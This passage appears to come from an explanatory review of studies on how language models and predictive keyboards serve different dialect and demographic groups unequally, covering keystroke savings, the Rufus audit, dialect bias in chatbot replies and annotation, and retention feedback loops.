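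Cabello and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues, who found that how easily an author's group could be detected from a model's internal representations was unrelated to how equally the model performed across groups. Researchers therefore have to measure completion gaps directly.

### Word prediction on keyboards

Matching a person's words on a phone keyboard helps them directly, because a correct prediction saves typing. Stoop and van den Bosch estimated the savings for 100 Dutch Twitter users in *Using idiolects and sociolects to improve word prediction* (2014). Their program suggested one word at a time while a simulated user typed the most recent tenth of each person's tweets. The simulated user accepted every correct suggestion immediately, which real people do not always do. In all the versions below, the program could also suggest words the user had recently typed.

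| Text the program learned from | Average keystrokes saved |
|---|---|
| General Dutch texts | 23.2% |
| The user's own earlier tweets | 26.7% |
| Own tweets and general texts | 29.7% |
| Own tweets, strangers' tweets and general texts | 31.2% |
| Own tweets, contacts' tweets and general texts | 33.9% |

Stoop and van den Bosch call the language of a user's contacts a sociolect, but these contacts were people who had exchanged messages with the user, not members of the same demographic group. The contacts' tweets saved 2.7 percentage points more than a similar amount of text from strangers. Savings differed far more between individual users. The best version saved 21.3 percent for one user and 56.2 percent for another.

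A user's own tweets, at most about 168,000 words, were more useful than 55 million words of general text. A keyboard that learns from its user can therefore partly correct a mismatch without knowing the person's age or ethnicity. It can also use the first letters of a word, so someone who types "do" may get "dorm" even if the keyboard suggested "room" before they started typing.

A larger mismatch can be an obstacle. *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Lackaff and Moner in which Irish speakers described frustration with autocorrection and prediction designed for English. The extra effort can push people toward typing in the majority language. But these users were writing in another language, so their experience is weak evidence about groups whose English differs only slightly.

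Newer writing tools suggest whole phrases. Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write four short texts in English, and gave 65 of them suggestions from GPT-4o. Its most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a favorite festival. Suggestions reduced writing time by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, which was not a significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans wrote faster per accepted suggestion. That measure divides a person's whole writing speed, not their gain in speed, by the number of suggestions they accepted, so it is lower for people who type slowly or accept many suggestions. Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans.

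They also report that Indians edited suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did, 63.5 percent compared with 59.4 percent. However, their test treated 100 random resamples of the same tasks as independent observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence that the suggestions saved Indians less effort.

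Another drawback is that the suggestions made Indians' writing more like Americans'. This makes it harder to judge a tool by how often its predictions match users' words, because matches can increase when users change what they write. People who know little English may be especially open to this influence. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, writers with elementary English overrode suggestions less often than any other group. They may have relied on the suggestions more without finding them any closer to what they wanted to write.

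Some people also do not want a tool to write like them. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants found it hurtful when tools failed to recognize names and expressions common in Black communities, but they were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to imitate African American English. Many valued help with sounding more professional, and a tool that always predicted their own first word would be less useful for that. The interviews show that people can want a tool to recognize their group's words without wanting it to reproduce them, but they cannot show how common these views are, because the sample was small and recruited partly through the lead researcher's social networks.

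### Search, insurance and legal work

The University of Copenhagen press release connects the completion gaps with search, insurance and legal work, none of which Zhang and colleagues tested. These uses mostly require a system to interpret words people have already written rather than predict their next ones. A search engine that would never predict "settee" can still find sofas for someone who types it. An insurer's model should treat a claim for a burned settee like one for a burned couch, but a completion score does not measure whether it does.

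A model trained on little of a group's language might predict and interpret that language poorly. Researchers could test this by collecting completions from a group of people, having the same people use a search engine or ask legal questions, and checking whether the people whose completions the model matches less often also get worse results.

The closest available test of the search claim is an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) gave Rufus 720 prompts in standard American English and five other varieties, some with typing errors. It gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Many of the errors occurred because the prompt left out a form of "to be". Rufus failed on 6 of 108 product questions that included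 the verb, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", it usually searched for other jackets instead of answering. It failed on 25 of the 36 questions without the verb.

This is a serious failure to serve people, but a cloze test would probably miss it. Harvey and colleagues converted the questions with software that changes grammar and some spellings but not vocabulary. A model could match every group's choice of nouns equally well and still fail on questions that omit "is". They also caution that software-generated prompts can reveal a model's bias against text in African American English but can't directly show bias against Black Americans.

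### Users who write differently

In a cloze study, the model receives the same sentence and gives the same answer no matter which group's words researchers compare it with. Only the list of accepted words changes, so the study cannot show whether a model treats one user differently from another. The Rufus audit and similar experiments vary the user's text and compare the model's responses.

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each to rate the replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties 25 percent more demeaning, 15 percent more condescending and 9 percent lower in comprehension than its replies to standard American and British English. The messages came from letters in some varieties and from Reddit,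 Twitter or text messages in others, which may account for part of the difference.

Fleisig and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 to imitate the style of each message. Native speakers rated these replies as 9 percent more stereotyping and 6 percent worse at comprehension. When GPT-4 imitated the messages, its replies showed better comprehension but even more stereotyping. In conversation, then, writing more like the user can make the service worse.

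In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 gave to different groups. In some areas, answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. Older users were less likely to get advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility.

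Most of the consistent differences were small. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the overall effects of gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to at most about 52.5 percent. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also chose questions on which the models were uncertain. Word choice may not be the cause of the differences, since people in different groups may have discussed different topics and some may have stated their identity outright.

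The effects are much larger when a model directly judges writing. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average, and less likely to call its writer hireable, by 31 points. When the race cue was a Black name instead of dialect, hireability rose by 3 points. A writer's dialect can thus affect a model's judgment differently from other signs of the same identity.

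Informality may explain part of the 77-point difference, since the African American versions used forms such as "ain't". Harvey and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier set of paired tweets, where workers paid to rewrite the tweets in standard English also made them more formal and removed swear words. But informality is a poor reason to consider a writer less intelligent, as 16 of the 19 models in Törnberg's experiment tended to do. Such judgments could do harm if an insurer or law firm used a model to assess people's letters, although the experiment covered neither setting.

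### Small gaps across many uses

A gap of a few points could still matter if people encounter it thousands of times. If every wrong prediction costs about the same, the total is:

extra cost = N × Δ × c

N is the number of predictions, Δ is the difference in the share of wrong predictions, and c is the time lost to each wrong prediction. If the median gap of 5.7 points in the English study applied to individual users, the worst-matched group would get 57 more wrong predictions per 1,000. At one second each, that is about a minute, which is trivial for one person but would add up to a great deal of time over millions of users.

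Each part of the formula needs its own evidence. Researchers would have to measure Δ in the product people use, after it has adapted to them. They would also have to check that the same group is worse off across products, because otherwise the differences partly cancel out. In the English study, the models were only weakly consistent in which groups they matched better. Researchers would have to estimate c by timing real users, who may ignore a wrong suggestion and keep typing.

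A gap could also grow over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens when poorly served users leave and developers retrain the system on data from those who remain:

users in the next round = ν × users now + b

If a constant share ν of a group's users stays each month and b new users join, the group's size settles at b / (1 − ν). Suppose 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of another stay each month, and equal numbers join. The groups then settle at 10b and about 6.7b, so a 5-point difference in retention produces a 60 to 40 split. Retraining can widen the gap, because the smaller group supplies less data and the system then fits it less well. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but random fluctuations started this feedback loop,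 and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared.

They also tested autocomplete with Mechanical Turk workers and found that a training method designed to protect the worst-served users made the minority group more satisfied, which supports the idea that prediction quality affects how people feel about a product. For completion gaps to cause the spiral, people would also have to abandon a product because its predictions are slightly worse, and its developer would have to retrain it on the remaining users' text. The 17 models in the English study had learned from books and web pages, not from their own users. A keyboard company could test whether worse predictions make people leave by randomly giving some users in each group a better-matched model, then recording how quickly people type and whether they still use the keyboard months later.
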